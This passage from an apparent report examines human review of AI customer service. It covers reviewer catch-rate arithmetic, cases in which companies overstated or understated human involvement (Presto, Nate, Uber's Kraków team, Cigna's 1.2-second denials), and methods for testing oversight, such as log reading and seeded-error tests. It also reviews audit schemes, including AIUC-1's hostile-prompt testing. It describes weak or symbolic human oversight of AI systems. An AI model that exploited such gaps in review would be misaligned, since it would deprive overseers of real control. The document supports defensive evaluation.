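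Review reduces the number of errors only if reviewers correct more drafts than they spoil. This means e × c must be greater than (1 − e) × b, where e is the share of drafts that are wrong, c is the share of wrong drafts that reviewers correct, and b is the share of correct drafts that they make wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 drafts are wrong, and reviewers correct 40% of those but spoil 1% of the rest. They fix 20 drafts and spoil about ten, so review prevents about ten errors. If the AI improves until only ten drafts are wrong, reviewers with the same rates will fix four and still spoil about ten, so review will add about six errors.

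This calculation treats all errors as equal. Reviewers who introduce ten small mistakes about delivery times but stop four wrong payments may still be worth their wages. Still, the calculation is a reason for a deployer to reconsider which drafts people review whenever the model improves, and to check reviewers' changes as well as their approvals.

### Green's argument and the reply

Green surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms, and argues that the policies have two flaws. The first is that people mostly can't do what the policies ask. They defer to algorithms or override them at the wrong times, and struggle to weigh an algorithm's advice against other considerations.

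The second flaw follows from the first. If officials believe a person will catch an algorithm's mistakes, they worry less about whether the algorithm is good enough to use. Requiring human oversight can therefore help a faulty system gain approval without making it safer. It also lets managers and vendors, who choose the system and decide how it works, blame the employee who approved the output when something goes wrong.

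Green gives the example of Austria's public employment service, which promoted a job-seeker assessment algorithm as objective and precise. When people raised concerns, the agency described it as only a second opinion that a person had to review. A vendor can similarly advertise an AI agent as outperforming people while relying on them to catch its errors.

*Who's really in the loop?*, a *Lancet* article by Abulibdeh and colleagues (summarised by Pakenham-Walsh, 2026), argues that human oversight in health care works more as symbolic reassurance than as protection, partly because clinicians have too little time to question the software's output. It calls for liability to shift from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the tools.

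This argument applies well to customer service in one respect, because a service agent who approves 20,000 drafts a year can't redesign the approval screen, hire colleagues or correct the model. A deployer that disciplines her for missing one wrong refund may leave the cause unfixed.

Green's evidence applies less well in another respect, because much of it concerns predictions that nobody can verify at the time, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Many customer service errors are easier to check. A reviewer who has the current returns policy and the order record can establish that the refund period is 30 days.

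The main reply is that organisations can design review to work. In a commentary described in Duke Health's *Comment*, van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen agree that a clinician's involvement isn't enough. They say effective oversight also requires knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it, and the practical ability to intervene. Many contact centres could meet these conditions for refunds, though probably not for every chat message. The conditions are plausible, but meeting them doesn't guarantee a high catch rate. The physicians in Biro's simulation were free to change any draft, but most of them still missed each error.

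The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Green accepts that research could probably improve human oversight, and doesn't recommend leaving algorithms to run alone. Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that its form of oversight works, and get public approval before it starts. A private company doesn't need public approval to install a chatbot, but it could sensibly adopt the same burden of proof. A deployer that wants to rely on human review to make an unreliable product acceptable should first show that its reviewers catch the errors it is worried about.

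### What raises catch rates

There is less evidence on how to improve review than there is that people miss errors. Green cites studies in which explanations of an algorithm's output didn't help people use it well, and others in which explanations made people trust the algorithm more even when it was wrong. Showing people how a model works made them worse at detecting its mistakes. Training and explicit instructions to verify the output didn't eliminate automation bias, although they may reduce it. Displaying the sources behind a draft, as Twilio's Agent Copilot does, is more promising because the service agent can check the draft against them instead of relying on the AI's explanation.

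Approval screens often leave out the facts a reviewer needs. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) compares four screens for approving AI agents' actions. The conventional screen omits the details of the action, the relevant policy, the agent's earlier actions and the cumulative consequences. In a contact centre, a reviewer using such a screen might not notice that a small refund was the fifth to the same account that month.

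Deployers can also ask for fewer approvals and make each request more informative. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission prompts should show whether an action is reversible. A service agent could then quickly approve a change to someone's delivery notes but take more time before sending money to a new account. This may raise the catch rate where errors do the most harm, even if the average rate doesn't improve.

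Some evidence suggests that people do better when they step in early. In Alibaba's trial of AI agents, Wang and colleagues found that when workers took over a chat on their own initiative, ratings were 0.52 points lower than in similar chats that people had handled throughout. The drop was nearly twice as large after handovers triggered by frustration. In those late handovers, workers also replied more slowly, sent fewer messages and did less to find out what had gone wrong. The workers chose when to step in, so they may have picked chats that were easier to rescue. The results also show only how well workers recovered from problems, not how often they noticed them.

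Using AI suggestions doesn't necessarily erode the skills that reviewers need. When the assistant at the software company broke down, service agents who had used it for a few months still handled chats faster than they had before it arrived. The gains were largest among agents who had followed its suggestions most closely, which suggests that they had learned from it. But the researchers measured only the length of chats during these breakdowns, so the agents may have been faster without being more accurate.

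People can catch many of an algorithm's errors in the right circumstances. Green acknowledges an evaluation that found child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of a screening tool's mistakes. A deployer can test how well its own staff catch errors by giving two groups of reviewers the same drafts, with the same planted errors, on different screens. It should also count the correct drafts each group rejects, because one group may catch more errors only by rejecting more drafts overall.

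## Cases in which the stated human role was compared with practice

The physicians in Biro's simulation missed errors, but they did see each draft. In the four cases below, outsiders found evidence that people did much more, or much less, than a company had claimed.

According to US authorities, Presto Automation and Nate claimed that software was doing work that people were actually doing. Uber and Cigna faced the opposite accusation, that staff who supposedly reviewed decisions did little more than sign off on them. A company that sells AI agents may have reason to understate human work to investors, who like software that can grow without new staff, and to overstate human review to regulators and end customers, who usually find human involvement reassuring.

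### Presto's off-site order takers

Presto sold restaurants Presto Voice, which took customers' orders at the drive-through. In five filings between October 2022 and May 2023, it claimed that the product eliminated human order taking. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US investment regulator, investigated. In a settled order from January 2025, *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc*, the SEC found that the first version built on Presto's own technology needed a person to enter every order.

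Software turned the customer's speech into text and displayed it to workers at other sites, mainly in the Philippines and India. A worker entered the order, and the software converted the confirmation into speech. In June 2023, Presto began piloting a more advanced version that could complete some orders without a worker. Workers still entered about 70% of the orders it handled between then and December.

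Presto also told investors that its "non-intervention" rate was above 95%, but it counted only interventions by the restaurant's own staff. In December 2023, it disclosed that the average rate for its own technology was 85%. At that average, staff at a restaurant using the first version would have stepped in on 150 of every 1,000 orders. Off-site workers would have entered all 1,000, including the 850 that a reader might assume the software had handled alone. An analyst who covered Presto's shares had thought the rate took any human intervention into account.

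Internal messages quoted in the order show that executives knew about the problem. In October 2022, one warned colleagues not to quote an "automation rate" to customers because it implied that nobody was supervising. The following January, another complained that Presto was giving investors a figure above 95% when the AI was "doing NONE of the work". Several other senior executives raised similar concerns, but Presto didn't correct its statements until it learned of the SEC's investigation.

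As late as August 2023, according to Gizmodo's *The Secret Behind AI Drive-Thrus*, Presto claimed that its product consistently took over 95% of orders "without any human intervention". It corrected this in three steps. In October, it disclosed that off-site workers entered and checked orders. In November, it said that more than 70% of orders needed them. In December, it explained that this figure applied only to the few restaurants in the pilot, and that at most of the other restaurants, 100% of orders needed the workers.

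Presto's largest customer used a version that ran on technology from another company, Hi Auto. Presto made the same claim about eliminating human order taking for those units, although the SEC found that it lacked a detailed understanding of how much human work they required. Many customer service vendors also build on other companies' products, so a vendor's statement about human involvement may be wrong because the vendor never learned how much human work the underlying product requires.

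Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings and agreed to a cease-and-desist order. The D&O Diary, a blog on company directors' liability, notes that the SEC imposed no civil penalty. The SEC had taken into account Presto's finances, its cooperation and its changes to its disclosures. Mira (2025) reports in *Presto Automation Transitions to Presto Phoenix* that a group of investors bought Presto's assets in December 2024, renamed the company and kept Presto Voice as its main product.

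The product may have worked fairly well for the restaurants. One executive had written that accuracy could reach 95% or more with people in the loop, and the product reduced the work of restaurant staff. But a deployer would still want to know that workers abroad were reading its customers' orders.

### Nate's purchasing assistants

Nate was a shopping app that promised to complete purchases on any retailer's website with one tap. Its founder, Albert Saniger, raised more than $40 million, partly by telling investors that AI made the purchases. In April 2025, prosecutors charged Saniger with fraud. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* that the true automation rate was effectively zero and that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre made the purchases by hand. Nate called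 these contractors "purchasing assistants". Saniger has pleaded not guilty, and no court has ruled on the allegations.

According to a parallel civil complaint by the SEC (2025), an employee of a venture capital fund asked Saniger in February 2020 about the failure rate "today in terms of when a human needs to get involved". Saniger replied that the success rate ranged from 93% to 97%, and was above 99% on the most important sites. The SEC alleges that people were completing virtually all orders manually at the time.

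The investor had asked about the present, but Saniger's 93% to 97% figure assumed a user base that "fairly represents the entire world", which Nate did not have. That mismatch was a warning sign. An answer about actual orders would have started with a count, such as 40 of last week's 1,000 purchases.

The same employee also tried the app, and the purchase went through. The SEC alleges that Saniger kept engineers on standby during demonstrations and gave staff a "VIP" list of potential investors' email addresses so that workers could complete those investors' orders quickly. A successful purchase therefore couldn't show whether software or a worker had completed it. An order from an account that Nate didn't recognise might have taken longer, and the delay might have raised questions, since Saniger had allegedly told another investor that an average order took ten seconds.

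According to prosecutors, Nate had an "automation rate dashboard", but Saniger restricted access to it and told employees that the data was a trade secret. In June 2021, the month Nate closed a $34 million funding round, an employee confirmed in a message to Saniger that the rate was "essentially zero". The company began using simple bots for some purchases that autumn.

Investors cared about the difference because manual work limits how fast a company can grow. CBS News reports that Saniger pitched a product capable of 10,000 transactions a day. If each one took a worker three minutes, 10,000 would require 500 hours of work a day, or more than 60 people on eight-hour shifts. Relying on workers also made the supposedly automated service vulnerable to storms. After a deadly tropical storm hit the Philippines in October 2021, Nate allegedly set up a second call centre, in Romania.

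Outsiders learned of the manual work from a news report in June 2022. Engadget's *Tech founder charged with fraud for 'AI'* quotes the report's main finding, from unnamed sources, that Nate handled between 60% and 100% of transactions manually during 2021. Nate then failed to raise more money and closed in January 2023.

In his alleged response to that report, Saniger used the phrase "humans-in-the-loop". According to *The First Real Test* (2026), a note on the case by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, he said Nate relied on such people only for payment risk, data labelling, training and certain "edge cases". These are all normal uses of the term. If the charges are true, the phrase made a workforce that did nearly everything sound like a small support team.

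In June 2026, Quinn Emanuel reported that Saniger was free on a $250,000 bond and that the criminal court had set a status conference for 5 November. The firm described the case as the first about AI disclosures to head towards trial, because companies and executives had resolved the earlier ones without a trial.

### Uber's Risk team in Kraków

Uber deactivated several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, which ended their income from the app. The drivers asked for the personal data behind the decisions. It mattered whether a person had really made those decisions, because European data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Token human involvement does not take a decision out of that category.

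Uber told the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that its software only signalled possible fraud, and that one or more members of its Risk team in Kraków then investigated each case manually. According to *April 2023*, WageIndicator's summary of the judgment of 4 April 2023, the court held that Uber had not shown the team's work to be much more than "a purely symbolic act".

The judges looked for signs that the staff could have changed the outcome. The staff had not contacted the drivers personally or given them a chance to tell their side. The court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the Risk team contacted a driver after a warning and a temporary block, and used that conversation to decide whether to make the deactivation permanent. A company that works this way should be able to find such cases easily.

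WageIndicator's summary ends with the claim that every case involved meaningful human intervention. This contradicts both the reasoning described just before it and the record kept by Eurofound, the EU agency for living and working conditions, according to which the court rejected Uber's attempt to rely on a "human in the loop".

The court did not establish how long the Kraków staff spent on each case or what they read, and they may have investigated some cases carefully. Uber lost on this point because it couldn't show that they had, so a deployer whose staff work carefully but keep no record of it could lose too.

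The drivers had asked for information, so the court didn't have to decide whether they had committed fraud. It ordered Uber to give them the data behind the deactivations, in a form that would let them check whether it was accurate and lawfully used. Uber had argued that it needed to protect its trade secrets, but the court found that this did not justify refusing the request outright. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch commentary on this and two related rulings about Uber and its rival Ola, Metikoš (2023) concludes that the court granted most of what the drivers wanted.

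In October 2023, a court found that Uber had still not provided the information as required and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, according to ADCU, the union that supported the drivers. Uber now faces a further Dutch claim, in which the foundation WIE International asked a court in 2026 to find that Uber's software unlawfully sets drivers' pay and allocates rides without any human intervention. This allegation goes further than the earlier case, in which Uber failed to show that its staff's review made much difference.

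### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States, used a system called PxDx to identify claims that it could reject as not medically necessary, and its doctors signed the rejections. In March 2023, the non-profit news organisation ProPublica reported that the system let doctors reject a claim on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. Company documents showed that the doctors had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

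At the reading speed Brysbaert estimated, a person reads about five words in 1.2 seconds. At 1.2 seconds each, the 300,000 denials would have taken doctors roughly 100 hours. If Cigna had allowed five minutes for each denial, doctors would have needed 25,000 hours, equivalent to nearly 80 of them working full-time for the two months.

A simple count of denials would have led to the same conclusion as the timing figure. ProPublica found that one doctor denied about 60,000 claims in a single month, according to the trade publication HealthLeaders. Even if the doctor had spent 160 hours that month on nothing but those claims, each would have received less than ten seconds.

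Cigna disputes this account. According to The Hospitalist, the company says it uses the technology to check the coding on standard, low-cost procedures and to pay doctors faster. This defence is reasonable for part of the process. If a policy covers a test only for certain diagnoses, software can compare the test and diagnosis codes, and a doctor adds little by repeating the comparison or signing the result. It would be more accurate to say that software compares the codes and a doctor signs the results in batches.

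The reporting led to an inquiry by a committee of the US House of Representatives. Two members of Cigna's health plans also filed a proposed class action in California, alleging that the company broke state rules requiring a "thorough, fair, and objective" review of each claim. According to HealthLeaders, they also allege that Cigna avoided this individual review by letting doctors reject claims in batches of hundreds or thousands. Cigna called the lawsuit "highly questionable". The Hospitalist and HealthLeaders were reporting on the complaint, not on a ruling.

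Cigna's software was a fairly simple matching system, not a language model, but a contact centre could easily copy the arrangement. Suppose an AI agent recommends refusing 500 refunds, and a supervisor ticks "select all" and then "approve". The log will show a named person, a time and a decision for every refund, even though nobody read the customers' emails.

### Few documented cases in customer support

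Presto is the closest of these cases to customer service, because its product spoke to the public on behalf of restaurants. No public case from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared a support vendor's claim of human review with records of what its reviewers did. The US Federal Trade Commission's August 2025 case against Air AI, which had advertised software to replace customer service staff, was about deceptive sales claims rather than how people reviewed the software's replies. The dispute over Air Canada's chatbot was about a wrong answer, not a claim of human review.

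Part of the explanation may be that support vendors say too little for anyone to prove them wrong. None of the 12 statements from Twilio, Microsoft and Genesys in the earlier table reported a measured practice, so a log of what reviewers did could not have disproved them. Presto, by contrast, published a percentage and claimed to have eliminated a human job.

People affected by customer service errors also have less reason to investigate. Nate's investors lost tens of millions of dollars, Uber's drivers lost their work, and Cigna's members faced unexpected medical bills. Someone who gets a wrong answer about a £30 kettle is unlikely to sue and probably doesn't know that the retailer promised a human check. The retailer might notice if it looked at its own records, but it has little reason to publish what it finds.

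The most detailed public data on what service agents do with AI output comes from companies, such as Alibaba, that chose to share their logs with researchers. The studies based on those logs measured what workers did, but were not designed to test claims in sales material.

### What exposed each gap

| Company | Most telling evidence | How it came out |
|---|---|---|
| Presto | Executives' messages and the off-site workers' role in every order | An SEC investigation, which also prompted Presto's own corrections |
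| Nate | An internal automation rate, a message confirming it and a large contract workforce | Unnamed sources spoke to a reporter, and US authorities later brought charges |
| Uber | No examples or figures to show that staff review affected decisions | Drivers took Uber to court |
| Cigna | Records of how many claims doctors denied and how fast | Reporters obtained company documents and interviewed former officials |

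In each case, the company held the decisive evidence, or should have, and outsiders needed legal powers or help from insiders to get it. Ordinary checks were not enough. At Nate, an investor who asked a direct question and tested the product still allegedly formed a false impression.

Staffing records are especially useful because they can show that a company has understated or overstated the human role. A vendor that says its software handles 97% of orders alone shouldn't need hundreds of people to place them. When a deployer says staff read every reply, a buyer can check whether it paid for enough hours to do so, even if nobody kept a timing log.

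Timing logs can disprove a claim of careful review more easily than they can prove it. Cigna's average of 1.2 seconds was too short for anyone to assess a medical file. If the average had been two minutes, some doctors might still have left a file open while they did something else, so a buyer would need to know what the doctors corrected.

Insiders can explain what the numbers mean. Presto's "non-intervention" rate was hard to interpret without knowing whose interventions it counted, and Presto executives were arguing about this, but their concerns did not lead to a correction for months. The SEC found that nobody at Presto was formally responsible for the accuracy of its filings. Companies face stricter legal duties over investor filings than over product cards, so a buyer could reasonably ask a vendor who checks its card.

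A published card would probably have contained none of this evidence. The cards described earlier have no field for the number of reviewers, the time they spend or the share of decisions they change. A card in Twilio's format would have recorded only whether there was a human in the loop. All four companies could have answered "Yes", because Presto and Nate had people doing most of the work, Uber had its team in Kraków, and Cigna had doctors signing the denials. A buyer could learn more by comparing the card with the vendor's advertising. For example, if an AI agent resolves 80% of conversations without a person, as its vendor advertises, people can't also be approving every reply.

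These four cases don't show how often vendors in general misdescribe human involvement, let alone how often those that sell customer service software do. The cases became public because someone lost enough money to complain, knew enough to talk to a reporter or had the power to demand documents. Companies whose reviewers do their jobs rarely make the news, and neither do companies whose false claims nobody has checked. We don't know how many companies are in either group.

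## What evidence to ask for beyond the card, and how to test it

A business buying customer service software is better placed to check human-in-the-loop claims than the outsiders who investigated Presto, Nate, Uber and Cigna. It can ask for evidence before it signs, and once the product is running, its own contact centre holds much of the evidence about human review. The steps below start with an email and end with tests that take days of staff time. The business can stop when the next step would cost more than the mistakes it might prevent.

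### Written answers about the product being bought

Buyers often ask vague questions about oversight. Interactions' *AI Vendor Trust Scorecard*, a vendor's list of questions for buyers to ask AI companies, includes "Describe your use of humans-in-the-loop for AI systems." An AI company could answer truthfully by describing only the contractors who label its training data.

A better question covers one version with one set of settings: "In the version you would supply on 1 March, configured as in your proposal, which messages, refunds and record changes can take effect before a person accepts them?" The answer should be a list, which a single counterexample would prove wrong.

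Microsoft's *Set up case resolution agent* lists four levels of automation for the Case Management Agent: full, "require agent confirmation", shadow mode and disabled. The level can differ by line of business, so the buyer needs a dated screenshot covering every line. Other products have policies worth asking about. For example, administrators of UiPath's automation software can now stop anyone from publishing an AI agent that has no human approval point, according to its *May 2026* (2026) release notes. A screenshot of that policy would show that the approval step exists, but not that anybody reads what they approve.

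Written questions can also clear up contradictions in a vendor's documents. Microsoft states that under "require agent confirmation" a service representative must review and send each email. According to its table of what happens in practice, the software in semi-autonomous mode drafts a solution and sends the email once it has enough information. This is probably careless wording, because elsewhere in the same column a representative does the sending. But this is the email that would promise the kettle's owner her refund, so a buyer should get a clear answer.

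### How to read a review log

A useful log shows who reviewed each draft, when they opened it, when they decided, what they decided and what they changed. The deployer should make sure the log exists. The Case Management Agent records how representatives respond to the AI's suggestions only if an administrator selects that option. The deployer can then download the data. A deployer that never selected the option may have no data to examine a year later.

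Before buying, a business has no log of its own, but it can ask for a redacted week of logs from the vendor's support team or from another deployer. It should pick the week itself, since a vendor will offer a good one.

This invented extract shows what to look for.

| Reviewer | Draft | Opened | Decided | Decision | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Refund, 90 words | 09:14:02 | 09:15:20 | Edited | £25 changed to £30 |
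| R2 | Refund, 110 words | 09:15:10 | 09:15:12 | Approved | None |
| R2 | Opening hours, 12 words | 09:15:13 | 09:15:17 | Approved | None |
| R3 | 40 refunds | Never | 11:30:00 | Approved | None |
| R4 | Delivery, 80 words | 12:58:40 | 13:41:05 | Approved | None |
| R5 | Refund, 95 words | 15:20:31 | 15:20:39 | Edited | "Hi" changed to "Hello" |

R1's entry is the best evidence of review, because R1 took 78 seconds and corrected the amount. R2 approved a 110-word refund email in two seconds, although an average reader would need about 28 seconds to read it. R2 also spent four seconds on a message about opening hours, which was enough. R3 approved 40 refunds at once without opening any of them, much as Cigna's doctors allegedly did with claims. R4's draft was open for 42 minutes over lunchtime, which is little evidence of how long anyone looked at it. R5's edit would raise the override rate,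 but eight seconds was hardly enough to check a refund.

Some of these entries could have innocent explanations. For example, R2 might have read the draft in a preview pane that the log doesn't record. The deployer should ask before drawing conclusions about a person, and look for patterns across hundreds of entries.

An average review time can't show whether reviewers spent longer on drafts about refunds than on drafts about opening hours, so the deployer needs the spread of review times for each kind of draft.

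The deployer should also compare the log with other records. If 20,000 replies went out and only 18,800 have an approval record, either 1,200 bypassed review or the logging failed. An approval stamped later than the email it approved suggests that the email went out before review. A reviewer account that is active 16 hours a day may be shared by several people or run by a script.

### Shadow running

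A log can't show how many wrong drafts there were to catch. Shadow running helps estimate that number before the software writes to anyone. Staff handle cases as usual while the software only records what it would have done.

Microsoft's *Use shadow mode for Case Management Agent predictions* (2026), a notice to administrators, announced shadow mode for general release on 31 May, although the setup instructions label it a preview. On live cases, the software records the end customer's apparent intent, a draft reply, proposed changes to the case record and a recommended next step. Administrators can then compare these with what staff did. Shadow runs use paid credits, as ordinary runs do.

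Staff shouldn't see the AI's proposals while they work, or they may copy them. A deployer might run shadow mode for two weeks and then draw 500 cases at random. An experienced employee would read the AI and human replies to each case without knowing which was which, and mark any errors in either. Counting disagreements isn't enough, because the human may have been wrong.

Suppose 25 of the 500 AI replies contain an error. That is 5%, with a 95% interval of roughly 3.4% to 7.3%. The deployer can compare this error rate with its override rate. If 5% of drafts are wrong and reviewers later change or reject only 2% of all drafts, they catch at most 40% of the errors, even if every change corrects an error.

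Shadow running tests only the AI's next step. If the AI would have asked the kettle's owner for a photograph, nobody learns how it would have handled the photograph, because the human agent didn't ask for one. The method also gives no catch rate, since nobody is reviewing the AI's drafts.

A deployer can start even earlier by testing on old cases. Microsoft offers a simulation, also in preview, that runs the Case Management Agent on up to 100 of them at a time. Microsoft's *Run case enrichment simulation to assess AI prediction quality* describes another tool, for the fields the software fills in on a case record. It shows the actual and predicted values side by side, reports how often they match for each field, and exports the results to Excel. This comparison is worth running even where people approve every reply, because they may rely on the case record.

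### A seeded-error test

A deployer can measure the catch rate by putting drafts it knows are wrong into the review queue and counting how many the reviewers stop or correct.

Suppose reviewers catch 42 of 60 planted wrong drafts, a catch rate of 70%. The standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 60), or about 5.9 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 12 points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 58% to 82%. That is precise enough to reject a claim that reviewers catch nearly everything, but not to distinguish a true rate of 65% from one of 75%.

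| Wrong drafts planted | 95% interval if reviewers catch 70% |
|---|---|
| 30 | 54% to 86% |
| 60 | 58% to 82% |
| 120 | 62% to 78% |
| 240 | 64% to 76% |
| 323 | 65% to 75% |

Halving the margin takes four times as many errors, but most deployers probably don't need 323. If a deployer won't rely on reviewers who catch fewer than half of errors, 60 errors will usually be enough to show that its reviewers meet that standard when their true catch rate is around 70%.

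The choice of errors affects the result more than the arithmetic does. Reviewers will catch a misspelled company name far more often than a refund period that was correct last year. The best source is the list of mistakes the product made during shadow running. The deployer can add rare but dangerous ones, such as cheerfully offering a replacement to a customer who wrote that her kettle had given her an electric shock.

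It should then report the types separately. If 30 of the 60 errors were wrong names and 30 were outdated policies, the 42 catches might consist of 28 names and 14 policies. The overall rate of 70% would hide that more than half of the policy errors got through.

The deployer also has to decide in advance what counts as a catch. Some physicians in Biro's simulation edited a faulty draft but left the error in, so a catch should count only if the reviewer removes the planted error or stops the draft. The deployer should also record how many correct drafts reviewers rejected over the same period.

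Planted errors mustn't reach real people, so the safest method is to invent the customers. The deployer creates test accounts with plausible names and order histories, gives them email addresses that it controls, and blocks the refund tool from paying them. If a reviewer approves a wrong draft, it goes to a test mailbox. A trial with a harmless draft will show whether messages arrive there.

Altering a draft meant for a real end customer is much riskier, even if another program is supposed to hold the message after approval. That program might fail, and even if it works, the customer would wait longer for a proper answer. After the test, the deployer should remove the test cases from its statistics and from any data that feeds its knowledge base. Otherwise, software that drafts articles from closed cases could present a planted refund period as policy.

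Reviewers should know that tests take place, but not when. If the 60 errors are spread over two weeks and 3,000 drafts, they make up 2% of the queue. Putting all 60 into one morning would be quicker, but the reviewers would soon notice and read more carefully than usual.

The deployer can combine the catch rate with the error rate from the shadow run. If 50 of every 1,000 drafts are wrong and reviewers catch 70% of them, about 15 wrong replies per 1,000 will go out. The ends of the catch-rate interval give a range of 9 to 21, and uncertainty about the error rate widens it further.

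### Repeat checks after a change

These results apply to one version of the software, one group of reviewers and one set of rules. A new base model, a new returns policy, a redesigned approval screen or a move from approval to full automation could change them, so it makes sense to repeat the checks after any such change. It also makes sense to repeat them on fixed dates, perhaps every quarter, because some changes arrive unannounced, as Microsoft's updates to Copilot do.

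Saved test questions make part of this less work. Gilboa (2026), in *Agent Evaluation in Microsoft Copilot Studio is now generally available*, describes a tool that runs the same set of questions whenever a deployer changes a prompt or a knowledge source. It needs no programming, and each run leaves a dated record of the test set and every result. It can also save time by generating up to 100 questions from the AI agent's own knowledge sources, but those sources may be out of date, so somebody should add questions with answers checked elsewhere.

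The deployer should compare test runs from before and after an update question by question. If 95 of 100 answers pass before the update and 93 pass after it, the update may have fixed four answers and broken six. If all six concern refunds, the update has made the product worse on an important topic.

Test questions check the software but not the deployer's reviewers, so the reviewers need a new seeded-error test after a major change. Comparing two tests with 60 errors each gives a fair chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 70% to 50%, but could easily miss a fall to 60%.

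### What outside assurance attests

Independent auditors can examine parts of a vendor's business that a buyer will never see. Vendors often display badges from these audits near statements about human oversight. Zendesk's *Secure, reliable AI built for service* tells deployers that their teams keep control with "humans in the loop", and illustrates its Copilot with "Edit" and "Approve" buttons. Badges for two AI assurance schemes appear further down. A reader could easily assume that an auditor has checked how people use those buttons.

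**SOC 2** is a report by certified public accountants under standards set by the AICPA, the American accounting profession's main body. SOC reports assess whether a service company's controls over customer data are suitably designed and work effectively (Journal of Accountancy, 2026). In the more demanding version, Type 2, auditors test the controls over several months, often by sampling records such as approvals for staff access. Vendors normally share the report only under a confidentiality agreement. It could cover human review if the vendor listed that as one of its controls, but only review by the vendor's own staff, not by the deployer's service agents, who work outside the vendor's organisation.

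These reports vary in quality. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility* relays accountants' warnings that software companies are putting the service's credibility at risk by promising quick, cheap reports. The AICPA has responded by giving more guidance to the peer reviewers who inspect audit firms' work, with early contact planned from June 2026, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. Plante Moran's *Why a high quality SOC examination report matters* (2026) notes that buyers and others relying on a report can look up the auditor's peer review status in an AICPA database.

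**ISO/IEC 42001** is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI, including its policies, risk assessments and responsibilities. A certification body audits the organisation by sampling documents and interviewing staff, and a separate accreditation board checks the certification body. India's board, NABCB, for example, assesses applicants against a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, using the checklist in its *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). Certificates usually last three years, with smaller audits in between. The certificate is generally public, but the audit report isn't.

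Vendors sometimes overstate what ISO 42001 can establish. Sierra, which sells AI agents for customer service, writes that the standard "ensures the AI agent acts in ways that are grounded and explainable". A well-managed company is more likely to build such an agent, but auditing its management doesn't ensure that any particular answer is right. An organisation can also choose the scope of its certificate, so a buyer should check that it includes the product they want.

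**AIUC-1**, launched in 2025 by the start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), is a standard for individual AI agents, so it comes closer to assessing the product itself. *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), by Schellman, the first audit firm authorised to assess against the standard, describes a process that takes four to eight weeks. AIUC identifies gaps, helps the vendor fix them and tests the agent with hostile prompts for faults such as invented answers, leaked data and unsafe actions. An audit firm then examines the evidence. AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter. Sensiba (2026), another accredited firm, says auditors look at production code, configuration and logs, which are better evidence than a policy document.

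One of the standard's controls, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Flag high risk outputs*, covers a system that flags risky outputs for human review. The control is optional in that copy. Typical evidence includes a policy that defines high-risk outputs, a screenshot of the detection rules and, as a supplement, documents or settings showing who reviews what. A vendor could supply all of this even if its reviewers approved everything without reading it. AIUC updates the standard every quarter, so a buyer should ask for the current wording.

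Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, raises a larger concern in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the products, issues the certificates and sells insurance that depends on them. Zeltser compares this to credit rating agencies, which took payment from the companies they rated and inflated their ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they would lose money on claims against a bad agent. That is reasonable if AIUC carries enough of the losses itself. When the voice AI company ElevenLabs took out the first such policy, AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026) credited "leading insurers" with offering the cover.

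| | SOC 2 | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | An accounting firm the vendor chooses | An accredited certification body | AIUC tests the agent; an audit firm the vendor chooses reviews evidence |
| What they sample | Records of controls within the scope the vendor sets | Policies, risk assessments, interviews and records | Responses to thousands of hostile prompts, plus code, settings and logs |
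| What the public can see | Usually nothing beyond the vendor's statement that it has a report | The certificate | Some certificates, in a public registry |
| Does anyone watch human review? | Only if the vendor includes it as a control | Auditors may check that a process exists | An optional control, usually tested through documents and settings |

None of the three requires anyone to measure how many errors a deployer's reviewers catch.

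Several customer service vendors hold these credentials. Intercom lists SOC 2, ISO 42001 and AIUC-1, and says AIUC-1 covers Fin, its AI agent. Intercom helped develop AIUC-1, so its view of the standard's value isn't independent. Zendesk announced its ISO 42001 certificate in *Zendesk achieves ISO 42001 certification* (Moissinac, 2025), and Sierra has one too. Sensiba carried out its first full AIUC-1 assessment on Cresta, which sells AI for contact centres, but its announcement doesn't give the outcome.

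The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, lists Ada's AIUC-1 certificate in its public registry (*STAR Registry Listing for Ada*, 2025). The entry is for version 1.0 of the standard and gives 22 July 2025 as the date of creation or renewal. Because AIUC-1 calls for annual reviews of a vendor's controls, a buyer who finds that date should ask for proof of a more recent review.

Zeltser advises buyers to ask which agent, tools, model versions and data flows an audit covered, and to request the latest quarterly results. According to ElevenLabs' *What is AIUC-1?*, the tests produce pass and fail rates for each category of risk, so a vendor should have numbers to show. In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering, which The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes as a combination of SOC 2 and AIUC-1. Buyers could press for it to include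 tests of human reviewers. A deployer can also seek ISO 42001 certification itself, since the standard applies to organisations that use AI as well as those that build it. The auditor would then examine the deployer's own oversight arrangements.

### What a small deployer can do alone

A shop with three employees can't make a large vendor answer a questionnaire, but it controls its own settings. It can require approval for refunds, let the software answer questions about opening hours, and turn on logging from the first day. It can also look up certificates and auditors in public databases.

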